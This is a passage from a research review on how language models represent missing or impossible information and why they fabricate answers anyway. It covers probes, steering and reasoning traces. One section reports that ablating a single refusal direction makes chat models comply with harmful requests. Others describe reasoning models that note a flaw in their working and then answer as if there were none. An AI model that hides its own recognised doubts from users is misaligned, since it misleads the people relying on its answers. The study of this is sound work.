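A default that familiarity switches off will fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less familiar name and one of the researchers on the project, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

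In the Batson case, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. In the Karpathy case, several of the features that had responded to Michael Jordan were active and were suppressing the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned down the suppressing features far enough, the "can't answer" features recovered and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

In the Karpathy case, the absence signal was itself suppressed, so the model fabricated an answer without registering that the fact was missing. In many of Flan-UL2's fabrications about passages, by contrast, the signal did at least raise the score of an abstention.

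The evidence for this comes from one question put to one model, and Lindsey and colleagues picked it from the cases where their method worked. They report that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The familiarity features were also weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so a probe might tell the two questions apart by the degree of familiarity. Some other part of the model might also have represented the missing fact without appearing in the graph. We would need a larger sample of wrong answers about familiar people to show that the misfire is common and that it hides the gap from an outside reader.

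### Wrong answers that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, collected such a sample by putting 12,293 questions about people to the base models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each question asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama answered 3,506 correctly. The researchers divided the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name.

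To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the name and compared the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens before and after. If the probabilities changed a great deal, the answer depended on the name. The cut-off was the average change for correct answers. This gave two groups:

- **Associated hallucinations** depend on the name more than the average correct answer does. The researchers' illustration is a model that claims Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two often occur together in text. Llama produced 1,406 of these.
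- **Unassociated hallucinations** fall below the cut-off. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and guesses that she was born in Portland is their illustration. Llama produced 7,381.

The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and many correct answers must also fall below it. The two groups are more like opposite ends of a scale than separate categories.

When these models recall a fact correctly, early layers build a representation of the person from the name, middle layers carry it to the end of the prompt, and late layers extract the requested fact. Cheang and colleagues disturbed each stage in turn. The disturbances affected associated hallucinations about as much as correct answers, and unassociated hallucinations much less. The middle-stage result follows from how the researchers had sorted the answers, as they acknowledge, but the early and late stages provide an independent check.

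The same division appeared in the hidden states at the end of the prompt. If little information about the person reaches that position, the state mostly reflects the wording of the question, which is the same for everyone. At layer 25, the states for unassociated hallucinations still resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. For correct answers and associated hallucinations, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, because each state had taken on details of a different person. A probe can easily detect unassociated hallucinations because their states cluster together, but associated hallucinations are much harder to detect because their states are as scattered as those for correct answers and occupy the same region.

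Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. For Llama, the AUROCs were:

| What the detector used | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden states at the end of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

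The best detector for Mistral did about the same, with scores of 0.92 and 0.63. These scores are directly relevant to the fabricated-cases test because the detectors compared only wrong answers with right ones. Unassociated hallucinations clearly pass that test. The score of 0.69 for associated hallucinations is above chance but too low to be of much use. At a moderate threshold, the detector caught 60% of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged about 8%.

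The last row of the table shows that page-view counts, which require no access to the model, separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers almost as well as the hidden states in the first row did. Much of what the probes detected could therefore be how well known the person is. That still counts as an absence signal, but it is about the person and only indirectly about the fact.

Training a model to decline had the same limit. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, with abstention as the right response, and 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of the unassociated kind but only 28% of the associated kind, about the same rate as for questions it would have answered correctly (29.5%). When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it declined only 33% of new ones.

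The first version of the paper had a blunter title, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know*, and concluded that models' hidden states encode only patterns of recall, not truthfulness. The later version says that hidden states *mainly* reflect recall. This softer wording fits the results better, because a score of 0.69 is weak evidence of a truthfulness signal. Both versions tested four kinds of facts about people, in small models that had not learned to decline to answer.

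The associated hallucinations may also include two kinds of error. In some, as in the Karpathy answer, the model may lack a fact and fill it in with something from the right field. In others, it may have learned something false. A model that has learned a wrong birthplace has no missing information to register, so its answer is a mistake rather than a fabrication. Blocking attention to the name can't distinguish the two, so the true score for familiar people with missing facts could be somewhat higher or lower than 0.69.

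### Predicting a wrong answer from the question alone

Researchers can also train a probe on whether the model's answer was right, rather than on whether the question was familiar. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) did this in *No Answer Needed* on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything, and used these states to build a mass-mean probe that separates questions the model went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong.

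They trained it on trivia questions and tested it on five other sets. For comparison, they trained a classifier using only a separate model's numerical summary of the question's text, and asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
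| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| The country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Winners of Olympic events | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so the trivia results alone could mean that the probe was only recognising hard questions. On birth years, cities and sums, the text classifier got much worse but the probe did not, which is better evidence that the probe detected something about the model's own knowledge. Questions about which country won a named Olympic event in a particular year were harder to predict, and only the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached 0.77.

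On the word problems, the probe performed close to chance for every model. One likely reason is that a model can detect at once whether it remembers a birth year, but whether it solves a word problem depends on steps it hasn't taken yet. This can't be the only reason, because probes trained on the word problems themselves did reasonably well. The hidden states therefore contained some information about coming maths errors, but in a different direction from the one for memory errors.

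Stated confidence was mostly a poor predictor of success, but a larger model's can sometimes be a good one. On simple sums, the percentages Llama 3.3 70B gave predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.91, better than the probe's 0.84.

Several models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt pushed them to answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. The questions behind them scored lowest on the probe, below those that the models tried to answer and got wrong. This order resembles the one that Slobodkin and colleagues saw with passages. The scores in the table somewhat overstate how well the probe detects fabrication, because the easiest wrong "answers" to detect were ones in which the model had not fabricated anything.

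Even when the model does attempt an answer, the probe predicts only that the answer will be wrong. This does not show that the model registers that a question has no answer.

Mistral 7B gave the writer A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892, ten years too late. The probe gave this question one of the highest scores among those Mistral answered wrong. Mistral plainly had some information about Milne, but not the year, so the probe failed on the same kind of question as Haiku's default did with Karpathy.

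### Which gaps can be read

When a subject is unfamiliar to a model, researchers can usually detect an internal signal that information is missing, even if the model makes up an answer. The signal is weak or absent when the subject is familiar and only the fact is missing. In the one such case that researchers have traced step by step, recognition of the name had suppressed the signal.

How much this matters depends on what people ask. Cheang and colleagues sorted their questions into three groups by the Wikipedia traffic of the person asked about. In the least popular group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. In the most popular group, the figures were 34% and 14%, so about three in ten wrong answers about well-known people were the kind that is hard for probes to detect. Llama 3 8B is a small model that often can't name a famous person's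 mother. Larger models recognise more names, and a greater share of their remaining errors may concern people and things they have some information about.

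## Maths and code questions that have no valid answer

The cotangent of −540° is undefined, because cotangent is cosine divided by sine, and the sine of −540° is zero. The Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` has no value either. `startswith` checks how a piece of text begins, but 1 is a number, so Python stops with an error. When Du and Hu asked language models questions like these, the models often answered anyway, for example with 0 for the cotangent or True for the code.

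These questions are useful for studying fabrication, even though they aren't missing any information, because their labels are reliable. The rules of mathematics and Python determine whether an expression has a value, whereas people can disagree about whether a passage answers a question.

Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, had already altered 150 school maths problems so that they no longer made sense, for instance by adding an undefined variable or contradictory conditions, and found that models were prone to inaccurate and confused replies. Du and Hu wanted to know what happens inside the model when it behaves in a similar way. It might not register that the question is impossible (an encoding failure), or it might register this without the signal leading it to say so (a routing failure). They conclude that routing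 failure is the better explanation.

### Finding the direction

Du and Hu used a language model to write 800 pairs of maths prompts in 16 categories and 800 pairs of code prompts in eight, then checked the pairs with software. Both prompts in a pair involve the same operation, such as division, but only one has a valid answer because the other, for example, divides by zero. The answerable and impossible prompts are about equally long, so length alone would distinguish them no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

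They then worked in four steps:

1. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, usually in a middle layer, and set half of the prompts aside for testing.
2. They took the answerable prompts in the other half and found the 100 directions along which these differ most from one another. They removed those directions from every state, expecting them to reflect mostly topic, wording and format.
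3. They computed a mean-difference direction from what was left, running from the answerable prompts to the impossible ones. This is the impossibility direction.
4. They scored each test prompt by the cosine between the impossibility direction and what was left of the prompt's own state.

A cosine measures how closely two directions line up. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For directions of length one, it is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, so the cosine between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6.

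Du and Hu tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on both sets. Across the 22 combinations, the average AUROC was 0.939 and the lowest was 0.841. The removal step made a modest difference, since the same method scored 0.907 without it. The 100 removed directions scored 0.890 on their own, so they contained much information about impossibility as well as about topic and format.

Results vary widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. Du and Hu give a breakdown for an earlier group of eight models, and the table shows the average and range for seven of the 24 categories.

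| Kind of question | Example | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent series | 1² + 2² + 3² + … | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Division by zero | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Undefined name in Python | `undef + 1` | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Position beyond the end of a list | `[1,2,3][10]` | 0.83 | 0.58–0.98 |
| Trigonometric function at an undefined point | tan(π/2) | 0.77 | 0.67–0.87 |
| Operation that the object does not have | `(5).append(1)` | 0.77 | 0.63–0.89 |
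| Inverse of a matrix that has none | rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.77 | 0.55–0.96 |

Du and Hu introduce the problem with the cotangent question and the `startswith` question, which belong to two of the categories where the signal is least reliable.

One likely reason is that some impossible questions are easy to recognise and others take several steps. A model has to reduce −540° to a familiar angle before it can tell that the cotangent is undefined, and it may not have done so by the end of the prompt. Another possibility is that the direction partly reflects wording. Du and Hu ruled out length and showed that the direction is poor at separating hard answerable questions from easy ones (0.61, against 0.96 for impossible questions), but they do not report how well a classifier could do using only the words. This matters because Wagner's hidden-state classifiers reached 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware,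 where wording is a strong cue, but only 0.69 to 0.73 on CREPE, where words alone gave 0.59.

This objection is weaker for division by zero, because the zero is both the visible cue and the reason the question has no answer. A direction that Du and Hu fitted on one set also lost only 0.080 AUROC on average when they tested it on another. Maths and code prompts share a few cues, but probably not enough to explain such a small drop.

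### The comparison with safety refusals

Researchers know more about how chat models decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted a model's average state on harmless instructions from its average state on harmful ones. When they removed the resulting direction from all layers, chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests began to comply. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests.

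Du and Hu reasoned that if models handled impossible questions through the same pathway as harmful requests, the impossibility direction should line up with the safety-refusal direction. They built a safety-refusal direction for each model from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and confirmed that it affected refusals in 20 of the 22 combinations. Its average cosine with the impossibility direction was 0.087, an angle of about 85°.

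With a cosine this low, moving a hidden state ten units along the safety-refusal direction shifts it by less than one unit along the impossibility direction. This is close to what unrelated directions would give, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The measured cosines were 2 to 13 times the random level, so the two directions do overlap slightly.

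The figure depends heavily on the removal step. Without it, in the full hidden states, the average cosine was 0.240, and for Gemma 3 4B on code it was 0.781. Du and Hu attribute about four fifths of this overlap to the 100 directions they removed, and interpret that part as shared topic and format. But those directions also separate impossible prompts from answerable ones fairly well, so some of the discarded overlap may reflect impossibility.

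Even a direction exactly at right angles to the refusal direction could still affect refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including replies to incomplete requests. Typical cosines between them were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet steering along almost any of them made models refuse nearly everything. In Gemma 2 9B, steering along the direction for incomplete requests raised refusals to 92% on requests the model should refuse and 94% on harmless ones. Which direction was used mostly affected the style of the refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) also found several directions that each control refusal, and showed that changing one direction can alter the effect of another even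 when they are at right angles.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict Du and Hu's in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They compared requests about things that don't exist with harmful requests on the same topic and in similar words, each with a harmless, answerable version as a control. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. In the final layers the directions diverged, one towards words about availability and uncertainty, the other towards words about law and privacy.

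The two findings are compatible, because Son and colleagues kept only requests that all six of their models refused. Their directions therefore largely reflect that the model is about to refuse, while Du and Hu's direction reflects a property of the question, regardless of what the model then does. Models may well have several separate signals that something is wrong with a request, and one shared mechanism for refusing.

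It is less clear that impossible maths should involve that mechanism. The correct reply to "84 ÷ 0" is "undefined", which is an answer, not a refusal. Du and Hu looked for explicit refusals such as "I cannot answer" in samples of 50 impossible prompts, from four models on both sets, and found none. The low cosine with safety refusal is therefore weak evidence about why a model answers 0 instead of "undefined".

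Another of their comparisons is more useful for this question. Using only impossible prompts, they took the average state before replies that acknowledged the problem and subtracted the average state before replies that answered anyway. Across six combinations of model and set, the resulting behaviour direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction, ranging from 0.16 to 0.59, and of only 0.08 with the safety refusal direction. Two more combinations, both from Qwen3 8B, gave similar values, but their labels were checked less thoroughly.

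### Steering along the impossibility direction

To test whether models use the signal, Du and Hu steered them along the impossibility direction at four strengths. Adding the direction should make a model claim that an answerable question has no valid answer. Subtracting it should make the model answer an impossible question when it had pointed out the problem without steering. They measured the share of prompts on which steering flipped the model's behaviour, counting only those on which it had behaved as expected without steering. They then subtracted the share that flipped under a random direction of the same size.

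The table gives the difference in percentage points at the best strength for each test.

| Model | Maths, adding | Maths, subtracting | Code, adding | Code, subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

The random-direction control rules out general disturbance as the cause, but the effects are somewhat inflated because Du and Hu picked the best of four strengths after seeing the results. Some of the groups were also small. For example, Gemma's 40-point effect on code is a net change of six prompts out of 15.

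Only Mistral 7B passed Du and Hu's threshold of 30 points in all four tests. Qwen3 14B failed both maths tests, even though the probe separated its impossible and answerable maths prompts almost perfectly (0.988).

Du and Hu suggest that steering fails when a push strong enough to change a model's reply also makes its output incoherent. At the second-highest strength, about 10% of Mistral's replies were repetitive or meaningless, compared with 32% to 46% for the other three models. Random pushes also did less damage to Mistral, which supports this explanation. But Du and Hu proposed it after seeing the results, and four models are too few to separate tolerance of strong pushes from other differences, such as how each company trained its model.

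The flip rates also depend on which replies are judged to acknowledge the problem. Du and Hu's first version searched for keywords, so it counted as an acknowledgement a reply that gave the result as 20 and then added that an index out of range would raise an error. In the current version, a language model helped label every reply under written rules, and the first author reviewed uncertain cases but not every reply. A second check of 37 apparent flips in Mistral's code replies overturned ten, although the best result for that test stayed at 35 points. Of the 24 effects, including those on passage questions, 17 shrank under the new rules. The remaining effects are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

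A more basic limitation is that neither test shows whether strengthening the signal would correct a fabricated answer. Adding the direction to answerable prompts creates new mistakes, and subtracting it undoes correct replies to prompts that the model had acknowledged were impossible.

In a broader experiment on 16 models, adding the direction at the best strength reduced the rate of fabricated answers to impossible prompts by an average of 13 percentage points on maths and 9 on code. Simple text rules labelled those replies, and the figures do not subtract the effect of adding a random direction. In an earlier round of steering, scored by keywords, the strengths that worked best on impossible prompts often made models wrongly reject many answerable ones. In the most extreme case, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters rejected every maths prompt, answerable or not.

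### Before post-training

Du and Hu compared six base models with their post-trained versions on the maths prompts to test whether post-training had pushed the safety-refusal and impossibility directions apart.

The base models already had the impossibility signal, with an average AUROC of 0.977. The signal's cosine similarity with the safety-refusal direction was also low before post-training. Post-training changed this cosine by between −0.008 and +0.110, with an average of +0.037.

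Du and Hu describe these changes as small. They are small on a scale that runs up to 1, but the largest, in Qwen3 8B, is about as large as the cosine between the two directions in a typical post-trained model. It is safe to conclude that the cosine was low both before and after.

The range of models is also narrow, since five of the six pairs are from the Qwen family. In the remaining pair, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, the cosine barely changed. But the base version rarely refuses harmful requests, so Du and Hu could not confirm that its "refusal" direction controls refusals. They also could not label base models' behaviour in the same way, so they could not make the same comparison for the behaviour direction, which is more relevant.

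### Is it routing that fails?

The case for a routing failure depends on the fabricated-cases test, which Du and Hu do not report, but their other figures allow a rough check. In the samples used to derive the behaviour direction, four models acknowledged the problem in 184 of 386 replies (48%). Mistral 7B did so for 29 of 50 maths prompts, and its AUROC on maths was 0.909.

If the probe ranked all the acknowledged prompts above every answerable one, its AUROC on the prompts that Mistral answered anyway would be (0.909 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.78. This is the lowest value it could have. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.97 for Qwen3 14B and 0.98 for Qwen3 8B. It assumes that the small samples are representative, but if Mistral's true rate of acknowledgement were 70%, the minimum would still be 0.70. So the signal was present in many of the maths cases where these models fabricated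 an answer, which supports Du and Hu's account more strongly than the evidence they present on this point.

This doesn't hold equally for every kind of question. Fabrications probably cluster in the harder categories, where the probe is weaker. If a model acknowledged the problem in half of the impossible trigonometry prompts and the AUROC for that category was 0.77, the AUROC on the other half could be as low as 0.54, barely better than guessing. A model that answers 0 for cot(−540°) may not have registered that the expression is undefined.

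The behaviour direction gives another reason to doubt a clean split between encoding and routing. Its cosine with the impossibility direction was positive in all eight combinations, although in three of them the uncertainty range included zero. A positive cosine means that the prompts a model acknowledged as impossible lie, on average, further along the impossibility direction than the ones it answered anyway, so the signal tends to be weaker where the model fabricates. Since these models acknowledge about half of the impossible prompts, the signal can evidently affect the reply. In many of the other cases it may be too weak to produce an acknowledgement, much as an abstention often ranked second among Flan-UL2's possible replies about passages.

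### Impossible questions and missing information

Du and Hu limit their main claims to questions that break a formal rule, and their results on passages support that caution. When they ran the same steering tests on SQuAD questions, adding the direction made models only 4 to 24 percentage points more likely to claim that an answerable question had no answer in the passage. They could not measure the effect of subtracting it because, before steering, the four models acknowledged a missing answer in only zero, one, two and four cases.

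Du (2026) found a similar boundary in an earlier paper, *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*. Du measured only how far a prompt's hidden state lay from the average for answerable prompts, without using any labelled failures. This distance gave an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84 on maths prompts but no reliable signal on factual ones. The factual result may reflect the method more than the models, since trained probes do find a signal when a passage lacks the answer.

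Du and Hu come closest to studying missing information with a set of school maths problems from *AbstentionBench*, some of which are unanswerable. In the earlier group of eight models, the direction derived from impossible maths prompts separated answerable from unanswerable problems with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.98. However, prompt length alone could separate them almost perfectly. When Du and Hu kept only problems of matching length, their method still averaged an AUROC of 0.799, but they did not test whether steering changed what the models wrote.

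## Reasoning models that notice a missing premise and answer anyway

In a typical school maths problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, so he runs 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres a week. If the problem doesn't give the length of a sprint, the answer is nine times an unknown number. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this a missing-premise problem, meaning one that had exactly one valid answer until a premise was removed. Unlike cot(−540°), the sprint problem becomes answerable as soon as the user supplies the missing number.

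Reasoning models write out their working before they reply. If the working includes a statement that a number is missing, researchers can read it without a probe and then check whether the reply gives a number anyway.

### Doubts in the working

Fan and colleagues made 582 missing-premise problems by deleting one number from each of a set of school word problems and checking by hand that the result could not be solved. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, abstained on 16.5% of them, counting replies that asked for the missing number. It wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on these problems and 1,226 on the complete versions. GPT-4o, which doesn't write long reasoning, abstained on 46.9% and used about 200 tokens. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had the highest abstention rate in the comparison, at 55.7%, so long reasoning doesn't always go with fabrication.

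In one problem, Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and the task is to find its original price, but the discount isn't given. GPT-4o asked for the discount. DeepSeek-R1 wrote early in its reasoning that the price was impossible to determine without it. Many paragraphs later, it assumed a 25% discount and answered $26.

To find out how common such doubts are, Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each paragraph of four reasoning models' working expressed a suspicion that the answer depended on some unspecified condition. GPT-4o found at least one such paragraph in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses. Across the four models, the figure ranged from 83.3% to 100%.

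These figures probably overstate how often the models recognised the gap. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 54 paragraphs per problem, so a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of paragraphs would flag 94% of responses even if the model never noticed anything. False alarms can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1's first doubt came around the second paragraph on average, and scattered errors would usually first appear much later. But Fan and colleagues don't report how often the judge found doubts in the working for complete problems. A paragraph raising the possibility that the book was on sale also counts as doubt, although the model hasn't concluded that anything is missing.

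DeepSeek-R1's reply about the book did call the 25% discount a common assumption, so the user could see where the $26 came from, and this is not a clear case of fabrication. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in which the same model's reply did not mention a contradiction in the question. The question says that Mariah used a quarter of a skein of yarn, her grandmother used half, and a skein is 364 yards long. It also says that Mariah used 182 yards, which is half a skein. The total is 273 yards if the quarter is right and 364 if the 182 is right. DeepSeek-R1 noted the contradiction in its working, decided to ignore the quarter, and replied "364".

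The yarn problem contains too much information rather than too little, but it shows that a model can write down a flaw and then leave it out of the answer. It is harder to establish how often this happens. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out the flaw in 4.0% of flawed problems when asked only to solve them, and in 74.2% when told to check for errors. They suggest that models like this one detect the flaws internally but don't report them. But as with the hints in the experiments on passages, the instruction may have led the model to look for flaws it hadn't already detected.

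### Interrupting the model

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tests this more systematically on five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 unanswerable problems from SUM, a set made up largely of altered competition problems. Some lack key information, while others have vague or unrealistic conditions or no question at all. The researchers prompted the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved.

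Even so, the models abstained on only 17.9% to 52.5% of the problems. On the rest, every model failed to reach a conclusion within 10,000 tokens more often than it gave an unsupported answer, so not all of these replies were fabrications.

The last column of the table shows how often the model correctly abstained when the researchers interrupted its reasoning at paragraph breaks, counting only problems that ended in an unsupported answer.

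| Model | Abstained | Gave an answer | Ran out of tokens | Share of answered problems with an abstention when interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9% | 29.3% | 52.9% | 36.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.4% | 23.5% | 54.1% | 19.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35.0% | 27.0% | 38.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 18.6% | 36.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.5% | 17.0% | 30.6% | 40.4% |

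In more than half of each model's fabricated cases, the model never correctly abstained when the researchers interrupted its reasoning. The title's claim that models err "knowingly" fits the remaining cases better, though even in those the models may have wavered. Across all interruptions in fabricated cases, the models said "I don't know" 6% to 37% of the time on average, compared with 70% to 87% in cases that ended in abstention. They also gave "I don't know" a probability 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in the abstention cases.

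The researchers also asked the models, at the same points, to explain why the question was unanswerable. In the fabricated cases, the models gave a correct explanation for 81% to 98% of the problems. This is weak evidence that they had already found the flaw, because the request told them that the question was unanswerable. It shows only that these models can find a flaw when told there is one.

### Probing the working

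The same researchers trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems. They sampled 1,000 tokens from each piece of working and read the output of a layer's attention step before the model added it to the residual stream. To judge a new problem, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose as the working progressed and ended above 80% for most models. The appendix to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports that the AUROC over the complete working was 0.88 to 0.94 on SUM and 0.87 to 0.97 on UMWP, a collection of simpler word problems that the researchers had not used for training.

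They don't report the test on fabricated cases, but the calculation used for Du and Hu's probes gives a minimum score. Qwen3-14B fabricated answers to 17.3% of the unanswerable UMWP problems, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.970, so the minimum is (0.970 − 0.827) / 0.173, or about 0.83. Across the five models, the minimum on UMWP ranges from 0.76 to 0.86. On SUM it is only 0.55 to 0.65, although the true scores there could be much higher.

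On UMWP, the probe picked out many of the problems that the models went on to answer anyway. But its input was hidden states from reasoning the models had already written. If that reasoning includes the sentence "the problem never defines this operation", the hidden states from that point on will probably reflect it. The researchers don't compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text, so the probe may have detected little that a careful reader of the reasoning would have missed.

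They also used the probe to intervene when its estimate passed a threshold, inserting an instruction into the model's reasoning and ending the reasoning there. The instruction told the model that the question might lack information, and that it should make no assumptions and reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depended on anything undefined. On the SUM test set, abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% for the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points, and for Qwen3-8B it rose slightly.

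Most of the new abstentions were on problems where the model would otherwise have run out of tokens. Fabricated answers fell from 27.8% to 15.7% for the weakest model and from 17.9% to 9.5% for the strongest. This improvement depended on the instruction, which told the model what the probe had found. When the researchers stopped the reasoning at the same probe threshold but left the instruction out, Qwen3-8B fabricated answers to 30.3% of the unanswerable problems, up from 16.6% with no intervention.

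### Missed gaps and ignored gaps

A low abstention rate can mean that a model rarely notices missing premises or that it notices them and answers anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measure these two cases separately in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, called Qwen3 and DeepSeek in the tables below.

 

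Gu and colleagues tested both models on missing-premise problems and on four parts of AbstentionBench, including medical questions. A language model judged whether each response had detected the missing conditions and, using a second prompt, whether the final answer was an abstention. Five people labelled 300 responses for each task, and the judge agreed with their labels on 95.7% of the detection cases and 96.3% of the abstention cases. The annotators also examined 200 abstentions and found that all of them identified what was missing.

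If a model abstains only after detecting a missing premise, its failures fall into two groups. The share of problems where it never detected the gap is 100% minus the detection rate, and the share where it detected the gap but answered anyway is the detection rate minus the abstention rate.

| Model and method | Detected | Abstained | Never detected | Detected but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
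| Qwen3, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 47.1% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3, prompt to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 27.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3, plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 27.1% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek, prompt to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 43.5% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek, plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 35.3% | 12.0% |
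| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 11.3% | 0.2% |

Qwen3's detection rate after plain reinforcement learning is uncertain. Gu and colleagues give it as 77.8% in their discussion but 69.4% in their results tables. With an abstention rate of 63.6%, the higher figure would mean that the model missed 22.2% of the gaps and detected another 14.2% but answered anyway. The lower figure would change those shares to 30.6% and 5.8%. The lower figure is probably right, because they also report that the model abstained in 91.7% of the cases it detected, and 63.6 is 91.6% of 69.4 but only 81.7% of 77.8.

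With either figure, the model failed to write that a premise was missing in most of the remaining failures (61% with the higher rate and 84% with the lower one). The same was true before any training, in 60% of Qwen3's failures and 67% of DeepSeek's. The original models noted the gap and answered anyway in between a third and two fifths of their failures. So these results don't support the claim that models usually know a premise is missing when they answer anyway, at least if knowing means having written it down.

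Fan and colleagues' much higher figures come partly from a looser standard. They counted a response if a single paragraph expressed doubt, whereas Gu and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the response had detected the missing conditions. The models and problems also differed. Some responses that Gu and colleagues count as "detected but answered" may not be fabrications, because they instructed annotators to treat an answer based on an assumed condition as a failure to abstain. A reply like the one about Kyle's book could be counted this way even though it disclosed its assumption.

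### What training changed

In plain reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight responses to each problem, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. On incomplete problems, abstaining earned 1 point and answering earned 0. On complete problems, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and abstaining lost 1.

For Qwen3, this raised the abstention rate by 42.5 points. Based on the detection rate in the tables, 16.5 of those points came from detecting more gaps and 26 from abstaining more often after a detection. A prompt telling the model to check whether it had enough information produced slightly more abstentions than plain reinforcement learning for Qwen3 and the same number for DeepSeek. The prompt also raised the detection rates, which suggests that the original models sometimes missed a gap because they hadn't checked for one.

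The reward may also explain why some detected gaps remained. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a premise being missing, and would solve the complete problem 90% of the time. Abstaining earns an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 points, while answering earns 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Abstaining scores higher only when the probability of a missing premise exceeds about 66%. Answering after a written doubt can therefore be the higher-scoring choice under this reward, so it doesn't necessarily mean the doubt had no effect.

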